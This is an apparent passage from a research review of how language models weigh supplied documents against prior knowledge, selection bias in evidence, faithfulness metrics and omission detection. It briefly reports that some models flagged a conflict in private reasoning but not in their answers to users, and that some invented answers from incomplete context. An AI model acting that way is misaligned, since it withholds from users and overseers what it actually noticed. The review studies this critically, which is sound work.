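A model could get a perfect score on all these tests by ignoring every document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) fixed this in *ClashEval* by including cases in which the document was right and the model was wrong. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each came with a passage that contained the answer, which they altered by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. The standard prompt told models to use the passage but did not forbid them to use what they already knew.

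| Model | Followed the document when only the model was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

A model that followed documents whether or not they were correct would have the same figure in both columns. Every model followed correct documents more often than wrong ones, by 59 percentage points for Claude Opus and about 22 for GPT-3.5. These models are long out of date, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models accept whatever documents say.

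Models were more likely to reject a document when its claim was further from the truth. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted passages that gave 30 mg and 45 mg, and answered 20 mg again when the passage gave 3 mg or 300 mg. It could roughly separate plausible doses from implausible ones even though its own answer was wrong.

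Confidence had a weaker effect. Wu and colleagues measured it as the probability the model assigned to its own answer. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, the model took the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest slope, a completely confident model would be only 45 points less likely to follow the document than one with no confidence.

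Adding four more documents on the same topic reduced how often GPT-4o followed the altered, incorrect one from 58% to 38%. The extra documents also left Claude Opus worse at using correct documents, so they may have made the altered passage less prominent rather than helped the models judge it.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, repeated part of ClashEval with newer models, using passages that were wrong by 20 to 200 years. Given these passages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still answered 43.0% of questions correctly, close to the 47.7% it could have reached by ignoring them and relying on prior knowledge. GPT-4o scored 42.3% out of a possible 50.0%. These results are some of the best evidence that models weigh documents against what they already know, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 16.3% out of a possible 48.0%.

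### Famous facts and earlier answers

Jeripity Venkata attributes the conflicting results to researchers having studied three different situations. When a model sees one document and nothing else prompts it to use its own knowledge, the document's quality should determine the answer. When the conversation contains both the model's own answer and the document, the answer should depend on how well the model knows the fact. When the instructions name the source to use, they should override both factors.

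To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and sorted them by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document was a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In one version, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered without the document, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a separate test with 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

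| Model | Followed the sentence: famous subjects, sentence alone | Famous subjects, after own answer | Obscure subjects, after own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 94.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 84.6% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 70.8% |

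After the models had given their own answers, they were less likely to follow a false sentence about a more famous subject, except for Gemini, where the effect was tiny. In a statistical model that used exact page views, the odds that a language model followed the false sentence were 31% to 40% lower when the subject had about 2.7 times as many views. Llama was also more likely to keep its correct answers than its wrong ones. When a prompt only reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

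The first column is evidence against the weighing view. When nothing prompted them to think about what they knew, the Claude and GPT models almost always gave up famous facts for a sentence with no source. The last column shows that the right information, or at least the model's own answer, was still available. Prior knowledge strongly limited these two models' acceptance of such sentences only when the instructions called for it.

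Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast. A program scored each reply by searching for the names, so a reply that mentioned the false director to correct the user could count as following the sentence. The message after the model's own answer warned that the new source disagreed, which may have caused part of the contrast. The instruction to rely on prior knowledge also said that the document might be wrong. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the document, so the older studies are the basis for the claim that quality decides the answer when a document stands alone.

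Telling a model to use its own knowledge may also work less well when the conflicting document is more plausible. Jeripity Venkata cites *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for prior knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it was given a highly plausible conflicting document.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes research in which altered documents swayed models more on facts that never change than on facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint. A sensible reader would do the opposite, trusting documents most on facts that change, such as who holds an office, because memory goes out of date. In that research, a fact's changeability predicted models' resistance to the documents better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found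 no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata. But those edits cover the whole entry rather than the fact in question, and few of the facts were of a kind that changes.

### The effect of wording

If models weighed documents against what they already know, small changes in wording should not matter much. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their basic prompt, they stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. They used 47,299 combinations of countries and false capitals, along with questions about athletes, authors, companies and languages.

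Some results fit the weighing view. Larger models kept the remembered answer more often. Most models also kept it more often for countries that people write about a lot, although this effect was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Replacing the one-line claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. This tests document quality more directly than Jeripity Venkata's test does, though a longer passage also gives the claim more space.

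But the wording at the end of the prompt could outweigh everything else. With the same false claim and the same knowledge, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time when the prompt ended with a plain question, and 95% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the same words for another country.

Repetition also had a large effect. In the Pythia models, an older open family, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97%. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the share from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it in several newer models.

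Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. They gave every model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and allowed only about ten tokens for an answer. The balance may vary less in an assistant that has time to reason, but the variation they found makes it risky to call any model "stubborn" or "trusting" based on one prompt.

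### Inside the model

Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle these conflicts. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. Some heads mostly help the model recall facts from training, and others mostly help it copy from the context. If these roles were fixed, an engineer could make a model rely less on documents by weakening the heads that copy from the context.

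Fouilhé and colleagues describe work by Li, Chen and Tong (2025) in which attention heads switched between favouring memory and favouring context when the conflict between the two became slightly stronger or weaker. This made changing one head an unreliable way to steer a model, and the effects of changing several heads did not simply add up.

Newer work looks instead at the model's overall internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each step. A "direction" is a particular way of changing all these numbers together. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction that shifts models between remembered and supplied answers. They learned it from simple factual conflicts, but in four model families it also made models use supplied information more in RAG and rule-following tasks.

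Pushing a model's internal state in some direction can change its answers even if the model never uses that direction on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested for this by varying how reliable a claim sounded. In one prompt the grass was definitely purple, and in another this was an unverified rumor. Qwen2.5-7B followed confident claims 90% of the time and rumors 14% of the time. They then swapped one component of the model's internal state between matching prompts, so that the model processed a rumor with the value from a confident claim, and vice versa. This removed 68% of the difference between confident claims and rumors in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model.

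These models seem to register how reliable a claim sounds and to use this when they choose an answer. But the mechanism is partly specific to the task. A direction learned from questions about colors removed only 9% of the difference on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction learned from those questions. The behavior was also fragile. In a related test with states and countries, adding a few redundant lines to the prompt cut the effect of stated reliability from 45–49 percentage points to 7–12.

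Curated papers rarely come with a label such as "unverified rumor". Each may appear in a respectable journal, use careful methods and reach a confident conclusion, so a model that responds to these cues would give the papers more weight.

Models may also detect a disagreement without resolving it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied seven models given documents that contradicted each other. The models' internal states showed signs of the conflict, but the models handled it poorly and favoured whichever evidence came earlier.

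### When a search is skewed

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) changed which documents reached the model, which makes their experiment closer to the case of the five papers. They used an automatic fact-checking system in which a small Llama model first writes an imaginary article about a claim. A program then searches a store of sentences from news and fact-checking sites for similar text, and the model gives a verdict based on what the program finds. They had the model write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one balanced, and ran a separate search with each.

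Across the 500 claims, only 42% of the documents found by either the supporting or the refuting search were found by both. Yet with the supporting search, the share of claims that the system judged "supported" rose only from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the share judged "refuted" fell from 66.8% to 62.8%. The refuting and balanced searches changed no verdict's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

Prior knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the model's apparent resistance to skewed evidence. If prior knowledge had kept the verdicts steady, they should have resembled the verdicts the model gave without documents, but the two sets agreed on only 31.2% of claims. The model answered "not enough evidence" 47% of the time without documents, compared with 2.4% with them.

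Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the documents may have differed in wording but not much in meaning. That is plausible, since a search for support in a store full of fact-checks will still find many refutations. The skew was also weaker than intended, because the model refused to write some of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

The small changes are also in totals, which can hide individual verdicts that moved in opposite directions. For example, one claim said that the American politician Matt Gaetz had been part of a company that paid 75 million in a hospice fraud case. The system's verdict was "conflicting evidence" after the supporting search, "refuted" after the refuting and balanced searches, and "not enough evidence" after its ordinary search.

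### Checking warnings more than reassurances

In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Liu and Gao asked models to judge whether pieces of computer code had a security flaw, and gave them notes from a tool that analyses code without running it. The models could verify the notes against the code. Some notes were false. A false assurance stated that flawed code contained a safety check it lacked, and a false alarm stated that repaired code lacked a check it had. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

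DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of flawed code, but false assurances lowered that to 64%. It correctly passed 67% of repaired code, and false alarms raised that to 79%. A false alarm apparently led the model to look for the check, which it found, while a false assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. The model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from the alarms' claim. Six of the seven models showed the asymmetry to some degree. The exception, Kimi K2.6, labelled nearly everything vulnerable, and its verdicts hardly changed with either kind of note.

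Lack of ability explains only part of this, because the DeepSeek model could have caught many of the false assurances it let through. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Some difference remained when they counted only pieces of code for which the model refuted every false note, so assurances may be somewhat harder to disprove.

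These models seem to have weighed the evidence mainly when a note pointed to a problem. This asymmetry appeared in work on code and may not apply to medical research. If it does, models will give less scrutiny to papers that all report success than to papers that report harm.

### Known facts and open questions

Even firm knowledge gives models limited protection against a false claim when the document supporting it is good. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took 86 advanced questions on health, psychology and economics that five recent models each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They picked the most believable wrong answer to each question and had a language model write an encyclopedia-style article supporting it. The models had to choose an answer, but they also wrote a justification of two to four sentences, where they could object.

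The models usually adopted the article's answer. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict with the model's prior knowledge. The psychology articles misled models most and drew the fewest objections. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer, though Gemini and the Qwen models sometimes mentioned it and followed the article anyway. Gemini and the two open models also noted the conflict more often in their private reasoning than in their responses to the user.

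Models mostly follow documents when their own knowledge is weak. Zhou and colleagues asked each question 32 times without a document to see how often the model got it right. On questions it got right at least 85% of the time, the model quickly stopped following the passage as the error in the passage's date grew. On questions it got right less than 30% of the time, it followed the passage in more than 70% of cases, even when the date was off by a century or more.

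A model can reasonably defer to a document on a question unfamiliar to it, but people usually collect papers on such questions. They supply papers on new treatments, narrow technical questions and disputes that the field has not settled, where a model is least likely to have a firm answer of its own.

A model can reject a false date by remembering the right one, but the papers in the running example contain nothing false to reject. Prior knowledge keeps a model from being misled by them only if it includes the missing trials, so even extensive knowledge of the treatment in general would not be enough. A model that knew of fifteen negative trials would be unlikely to be misled.

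The same arithmetic can produce resistance in one case and selection neglect in another. Suppose that a model treats every supplied set as a random sample, and that the set favours a claim by a likelihood ratio of 243, as the five positive papers did. If the claim contradicts a fact the model knows well, its starting odds might be 1 to 1,000. The documents raise them to 243 to 1,000, a probability of about 20%, so the model keeps its own answer. On the treatment question, where the model starts out less sure, the same ratio gives the earlier 98%, when the right figure for a user who picked only the positive papers is 40%. In both cases the model weighs the documents correctly against its prior knowledge but makes no allowance for how anyone chose them.

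High scores on knowledge-conflict tests reveal little about selection neglect. To measure it, the tests would have to use true but selected documents, on questions where the model starts out unsure, and compare its answer with one that takes the selection into account. The tests also usually leave out the user's own opinion. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* notes that earlier studies set a model's knowledge against either a document or a user, but not both. Someone who supplies five favourable papers may well reveal the answer they hope for.

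Models may draw on prior knowledge even less with real documents than with experimental ones. In the research Augenstein describes, artificial datasets exaggerated how often models reject what they read, and documents retrieved by a search rarely conflicted openly with prior knowledge.

Models do better when the context contains at least one dissenting source. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports that misleading documents written from scratch could reduce the share of correct answers to health questions to nearly zero. Adding a single helpful document to the misleading ones improved the answers substantially. If a user supplies a one-sided set of papers, that helpful document would be among those left out. Misleading documents also did less harm to answers about COVID-19 than to answers about general health.

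## The view that following the supplied documents is correct

Following the documents can also be what a user needs. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two standard reasons for supplying documents: a model can't know about events after its training, and it memorises facts poorly if its training data rarely mention them. The case is stronger for private material that a model has never seen, such as a company's contracts or a patient's test results. The model's memory of what such contracts usually contain is more likely to mislead it than to reveal an error in them.

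A model that overrides good documents is also unreliable. Models in the ClashEval experiment sometimes did not adopt a document's correct answer when their own was wrong. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes a model that names Apple as the developer of macOS even when given a passage that names the BBC. The model's answer is correct, but the same behavior would produce an error if Apple had sold the system after the model's training ended.

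Another argument for following the supplied documents is the division of labour. If a hospital has a committee that chooses its clinical guidelines, it doesn't want a model to override the committee's choices. Staff can check the model's answers against the guidelines and trace any error to a document, but only if the model doesn't mix in information from its training. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* takes as given which passage a model should follow and studies only how to make the model follow it. That makes sense when someone has vetted the passage, but in the running example only the user has vetted the five papers.

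### How developers score faithfulness

Ragas, the framework that Es and colleagues built, scores context faithfulness in two steps. A language model first breaks an answer into short statements. It then judges whether each statement can be inferred from the context. The score is:

F = supported statements ÷ all statements

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same ratio.

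Suppose a model reads the five favourable papers and produces four statements: five trials tested the treatment, each found a benefit, none reported serious harm, and the treatment works. The papers support all four, so the score is 4 ÷ 4, or 1. If the model also says that the user may have picked these papers from a larger literature, and that several other trials found no benefit, a strict judge would lower the score to 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, because nothing in the papers supports either addition. The second answer scores lower even though it is more useful to someone deciding whether to take the treatment.

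Ragas has two other measures, and neither would expose the problem. Answer relevance measures how closely the answer matches the question, regardless of whether the answer is true. Context relevance is the share of sentences in the context that help to answer the question. Five papers on the right topic can score highly, and a missing paper can't lower the score because the calculation uses only the sentences supplied.

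Es and colleagues tested their measures, called Ragas, on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were missing from the model's training data. To test the faithfulness measure, two people compared an answer written from the page with one written without it and chose the more faithful. Ragas scores matched their choices 95% of the time. In this setting the documents were a better source than the model's training, so it makes sense to reward answers that stick to them.

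Specialists know that an answer can be faithful to its context and still be false. A survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context, and *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) also separates faithfulness from correctness about the world. If the evidence is one-sided, a faithful answer can be false even when every sentence in the context is correct.

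Some newer tests are stricter. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of contexts that differ only in the key information, and requires a model to answer when the context contains enough evidence and abstain when it doesn't. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a test called FaithEval, in which the model must answer "unknown" to 2,400 questions whose documents lack a necessary detail and point out the conflict in 1,500 whose documents contradict each other. *Thomson* relates both situations to legal practice, where case files are often incomplete and searches return contradictory material.

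These tests reward some kinds of flagging, but the five papers would probably count as sufficient context because they contain an apparent answer to the question and don't contradict each other.

Another measure, context recall, comes closer, and *ragR* (2026), a software package that uses measures based on Ragas, includes it to help detect incomplete context. But the package's evaluation records also contain a reference answer for each question, which a developer can write for a test set but a user asking whether a treatment works doesn't have. If the developer writes that answer from the same one-sided collection, context recall won't reveal the missing evidence either.

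### Three requests about the same papers

Whether a model is correct to follow the supplied documents depends on what the user wants to know. A user who supplies the five positive papers might be asking any of three questions.

A user who asks "What do these papers say?" is asking for a summary. However the papers were selected, the right answer is that all five report a benefit, along with its size and any weaknesses in the methods. A model that recalls a negative trial shouldn't include it as though it were in the papers. The model has no general duty to warn that the set may be one-sided, but it would have a reason to if the user were clearly about to treat the summary as a verdict on the treatment, for example by putting it in a leaflet for patients.

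The question "What is true, given these papers?" is more ambiguous. The user may want the model to assume that the papers are accurate, which is different from assuming that they are representative. In the running example, the treatment is 98% likely to work if the model treats the papers as a random sample, but only 53% likely if it allows a 10% chance that the user picked positive results. A good answer could use either figure, but it should state the assumption behind it.

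A user who asks what is true should get an answer based on everything the model has learned or can find. If the model has learned that fifteen other trials found no benefit, leaving them out would be a serious failure, however accurately it described the five supplied papers. If it has no information about other trials, its answer should include the caveat that it rests on five papers chosen in an unknown way, and the model should search for more if it can.

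Few users phrase the request this carefully. They attach the papers and type "does this work?", which could have the second meaning or the third. The user's purpose often makes the meaning clear. A student summarizing set readings is asking for something different from a patient choosing a treatment. When the purpose doesn't make it clear, the model can summarize what the papers report and then separately assess how far that settles the question.

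A developer can also change the request without the user knowing. Suppose a company builds a health assistant and instructs the model to answer only from the supplied documents. A customer who asks "is this safe?" wants to know whether it is safe, but is told only what the company's documents say. The model has followed its instructions, but the customer needs to know that the answer is limited to those documents.

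A warning on every answer would be a poor solution, because a user who supplied every existing trial would get the same caveat as one who supplied a few favourable ones, and people would soon stop reading it. The more the choice of documents could change the answer, the stronger the model's duty to flag that choice should be.

### The presumption of cooperation

People normally assume that whoever is talking to them is trying to help. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on this assumption, which leads listeners to expect that what a speaker says is relevant, truthful and as informative as the purpose requires. By the same reasoning, a model given the five papers can assume that they bear on the question and that the user would have mentioned any important contrary trials they knew of.

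Both are reasonable, but they don't make the papers representative. All five can be relevant, and the missing fifteen can be relevant too. A user can only mention trials they know about, so their good faith doesn't rule out a biased selection. Someone who searched for "benefits of" and the treatment's name, for example, may unknowingly pass on a heavily selected set.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, similarly argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that several alleged biases are reasonable responses to a model's situation. One of his cases is an experiment by Jones and Steinhardt on two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen. They gave the models programming problems with a tempting but wrong partial solution at the start of each prompt. The models solved fewer problems and often copied the wrong lines into their own code. Jones and Steinhardt described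 this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value.

Thorstad replies that the added code was relevant, since it closely resembled the right solution and could even include its opening lines. Using relevant information isn't a bias unless the model uses it too much, and Jones and Steinhardt did not show that the models did. He adds that the models could have presumed the code was relevant even if it wasn't, because they learned mainly from prompts people wrote to get help and so had little reason to expect manipulation. He compares them to readers of his paper, who have no reason to suspect that he has lied about the studies in it.

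This is a good defence of a model that didn't suspect a trick, but a weaker defence of selection neglect, because even a model that strongly presumes good faith should let its small remaining doubt lower its estimate.

Another of Thorstad's cases supports the opposite conclusion. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 on descriptions of pairs of drugs, 85.2% of which involved no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and objected that the model leaned towards "no interaction" instead of guessing evenly among the five categories. Thorstad answers that a rational reasoner should use what it has learned about how common each category is. By the same logic, a model should use what it has learned about how people choose papers. Its training data very probably include many press releases, opinion pieces and online arguments whose writers cited only the studies that supported their position.

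In a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Thorstad accepts that models show framing effects and that these are undesirable. In the standard example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the preferred response changes when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. The new wording adds no information that could justify the change. Supplied papers do contain information, so by Thorstad's standard an experimenter who alleges selection neglect would have to show that a model moved too far towards their conclusions.

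### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far models defer to supplied evidence when it is absurd. They took 203 questions about medical treatments from Cochrane systematic reviews. Each question came with the clinical trials that experts had judged sufficient to answer it, about two on average. They then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials with a made-up word such as "blirbex", a different real treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. They changed nothing else in the resulting 809 records.

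Nine models answered, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and a small model trained for medicine. All date from 2025 or earlier. In one format they wrote a rationale and a full answer, then chose "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". In the other they replied freely, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each reply one of the four labels. Mo and colleagues also varied the prompt, leaving out the trials in one version and encouraging scepticism in another.

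Without the trials, models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones, but with the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. They responded to objects and poisons much as they did to made-up words, and no model refused to answer. The sceptical prompt helped a little, but even with it, replacing the real treatment with an altered one raised no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by as much as 13 percentage points. Larger models did no better than small ones, and medical training did not help.

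The models' written reasoning was no more critical. With trials in the context, up to 80% of responses about poisons gave no sign that anything was wrong. One model set out to calculate the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group. Another suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. Explicit objections were rare. In one, a model questioned an article's reliability because cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment.

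A defender of deference can partly answer this. The questions began "Given these studies" and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same, which is close to asking what the papers report. If a trial found that patients did better with a bowling ball, "higher" is an accurate answer. Deference was plainly right for the made-up words, because "blirbex" could be a new drug. Mo and colleagues say that models should usually follow the context, and they don't prescribe how a model should respond in every such case.

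But the models could have given the accurate answer and added a warning, since both formats left room for one. A competent research assistant who found a ladder listed as a medicine would report the result and ask whether something had gone wrong with the file. Presuming that the documents are relevant can't excuse saying nothing here, because the text itself shows that something is wrong.

The trials in this experiment were false rather than selectively chosen, so it doesn't measure selection neglect. It is an easier test of whether a model flags problems, because the model could spot this one by reading the documents.

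### A statute without the ruling

Legal questions can test how models use accurate documents when the user wants to know what is true. A search tool may find a statute but miss the court ruling that limits it. In *Reasoning Over Recall*, Kannan Murugapandian (2026) tested this situation with 239 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question once without documents and once with statutes from a retrieval system set up to withhold the most important ruling. Combined accuracy fell from 87% without documents to 78% with them, an effect Murugapandian calls "statutory myopia".

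Nearly all of the overall drop came from questions about hearsay, which is roughly evidence about what someone said outside court. Murugapandian's slides for a talk on the study, *Judgement Day* (2026), break the results down by task. Accuracy fell from 77% to 56% on 94 hearsay questions and by 2 points on 50 questions about whether a court has authority over a defendant. It did not change on 95 questions about trademarks.

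Murugapandian attributes the hearsay result to *Crawford v. Washington*, a Supreme Court ruling that excludes some out-of-court statements even when the rules of evidence would admit them. On this account, models drew on *Crawford* when they had no documents but not when they were given the rules. But *LegalBench* (2023) defines the task as deciding whether evidence is hearsay, and notes that much hearsay is admissible under exceptions. *Crawford* concerns admissibility, so it shouldn't change the right answer. A simpler explanation is that the retrieved rules included the exceptions, and the models treated "admissible" as if it meant "not hearsay".

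Murugapandian never gave the models the statute and the ruling together, so the experiment can't show whether the harm came from the missing ruling or from adding any legal text at all. In a manual check of 25 hearsay failures, 40% involved retrieved text that wasn't relevant enough to the question. Murugapandian also ran no significance tests and describes withholding the ruling as an artificial worst case.

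The instructions also affected the results. According to Murugapandian's *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"*, each model answered in three judicial roles. When given the statutes, DeepSeek R1 lost 12.1 points in the role of a strict reader of the text, told to ignore intent and consequences, while Gemini lost only 3.8 in the role of a judge concerned with real-world effects. Telling a model to stick closely to the text may therefore make it more vulnerable to omissions in the text.

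These models did worse on hearsay with accurate documents than with none, whatever the reason. That is a reason not to defer to supplied documents as a general policy, though not a reason to avoid following a complete set. The scoring used only the final verdict, so it does not show whether the models mentioned that case law might be missing. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with statutes spread across several linked documents. Models often invented answers when the context was incomplete, and models adapted to the field were more likely to do so when a key provision was missing.

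### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. It mostly sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, so that Claude can act well in situations that fixed rules would fail to anticipate. This approach suits requests that come with documents, because neither "follow the documents" nor "always warn the user" is right for all three requests.

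*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

A user who attaches five accurate papers and asks whether a treatment works is often assuming that the papers represent the research, and nothing in them supports that assumption. A model has a reason to mention the assumption if it counts it as an unsupported premise, but it will find nothing to correct if it checks only the user's explicit claims.

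## Whether models notice that evidence is missing

A model can suspect that a user picked five favourable papers only if it first considers that other papers may exist. Papers left out at random give it no reason to lower its estimate, so it must also suppose that the results affected which papers it received. A model could therefore be very good at noticing missing papers and still fail to account for selection.

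A model that has both the full record and a shortened copy can find what was removed by comparing them. If it has only the shortened copy, it must judge from the description of the source whether the evidence covers the question. The five papers require this judgement. Comparing two texts is easier to test, though, and the results help explain why models have trouble noticing missing evidence.

### Finding deleted text

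Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have done the task perfectly. The score was:

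F1 = 2 × deleted lines correctly listed ÷ (lines listed + lines deleted)

If a poem lost ten lines and a model lists eight lines as missing, six of them correctly, the model scores 12 ÷ 18, or 67%. A model that copied out a whole 100-line poem would catch all ten deletions but score only 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
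| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 45.0% | 31.3% | 35.5% | 52.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, when it reasoned at length before answering. No model scored above 40% on code changes. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines instead of deleting real ones, the three models in the table scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. So the length of the texts and the number of edits can't explain the low scores.

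Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier parts of a text. Attention can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to pick out. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line", and scores rose a great deal (last column).

The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model exactly where to look, which would help whatever made the task difficult. Even with every gap marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9% on code changes, so having nothing to attend to can't be the whole problem.

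Newer models do much better on parts of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a format for reproducible evaluations, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes it scored 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on which of two procedures was used to rebuild the test from the original paper. Claude 4 Sonnet is already an old model, so two of the three tasks are probably no longer hard for current models. Fu and colleagues had warned that solving their test would not prove that models handle omissions well, because it covers only cases where text has been deleted and the model is also shown the original.

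A harder version of the task removes a fact instead of a line. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI "judges", models that check a doctor's note against the transcript of the consultation. They counted how often a judge gave the lower score to the flawed note in a pair that differed by a single error. Guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. They cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

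Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several judgements did not solve the problem. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best prompt of this kind caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues reason that a question like "does the note mention the allergy?" gives a model something specific to check, which "is anything missing?" does not.

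A model can miss omissions even when it has a full list of candidates, if it doesn't work through the list. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a model was given all 15 candidate words and a clear rule for which ones belonged, then reviewed an answer key. It spotted wrongly included words more often than it raised false alarms, but it restored missing words no more often than it proposed unneeded additions to a complete key.

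For the five papers, a register of every trial of the treatment would be the equivalent of the transcript. A model with the register could check whether each trial appears in the papers. Without it, the model has to judge whether the set is likely to be complete, using only the papers and what the user says about them.

### Judging whether a source covers the question

Suppose someone asks whether any paper at MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model is given a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the official index of only the main track, the answer is unknown because a matching paper could be missing from the list.

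Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built a test called CROWN-QA around this example. Their rule is that a missing item justifies a "no" only if the source is complete for what it covers, and what it covers includes everything the question asks about. A model can break the rule in two ways. Over-closure is answering "no" when the source leaves the question open. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the source settles it. The rates are:

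over-closure rate = P(model answers "no" | correct answer is "unknown")

under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown" | correct answer is "no")

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how they describe the source, so the correct answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other. Three small models answered them, first with a basic prompt and then with several others, including one that contained the rule and an instruction to reason step by step.

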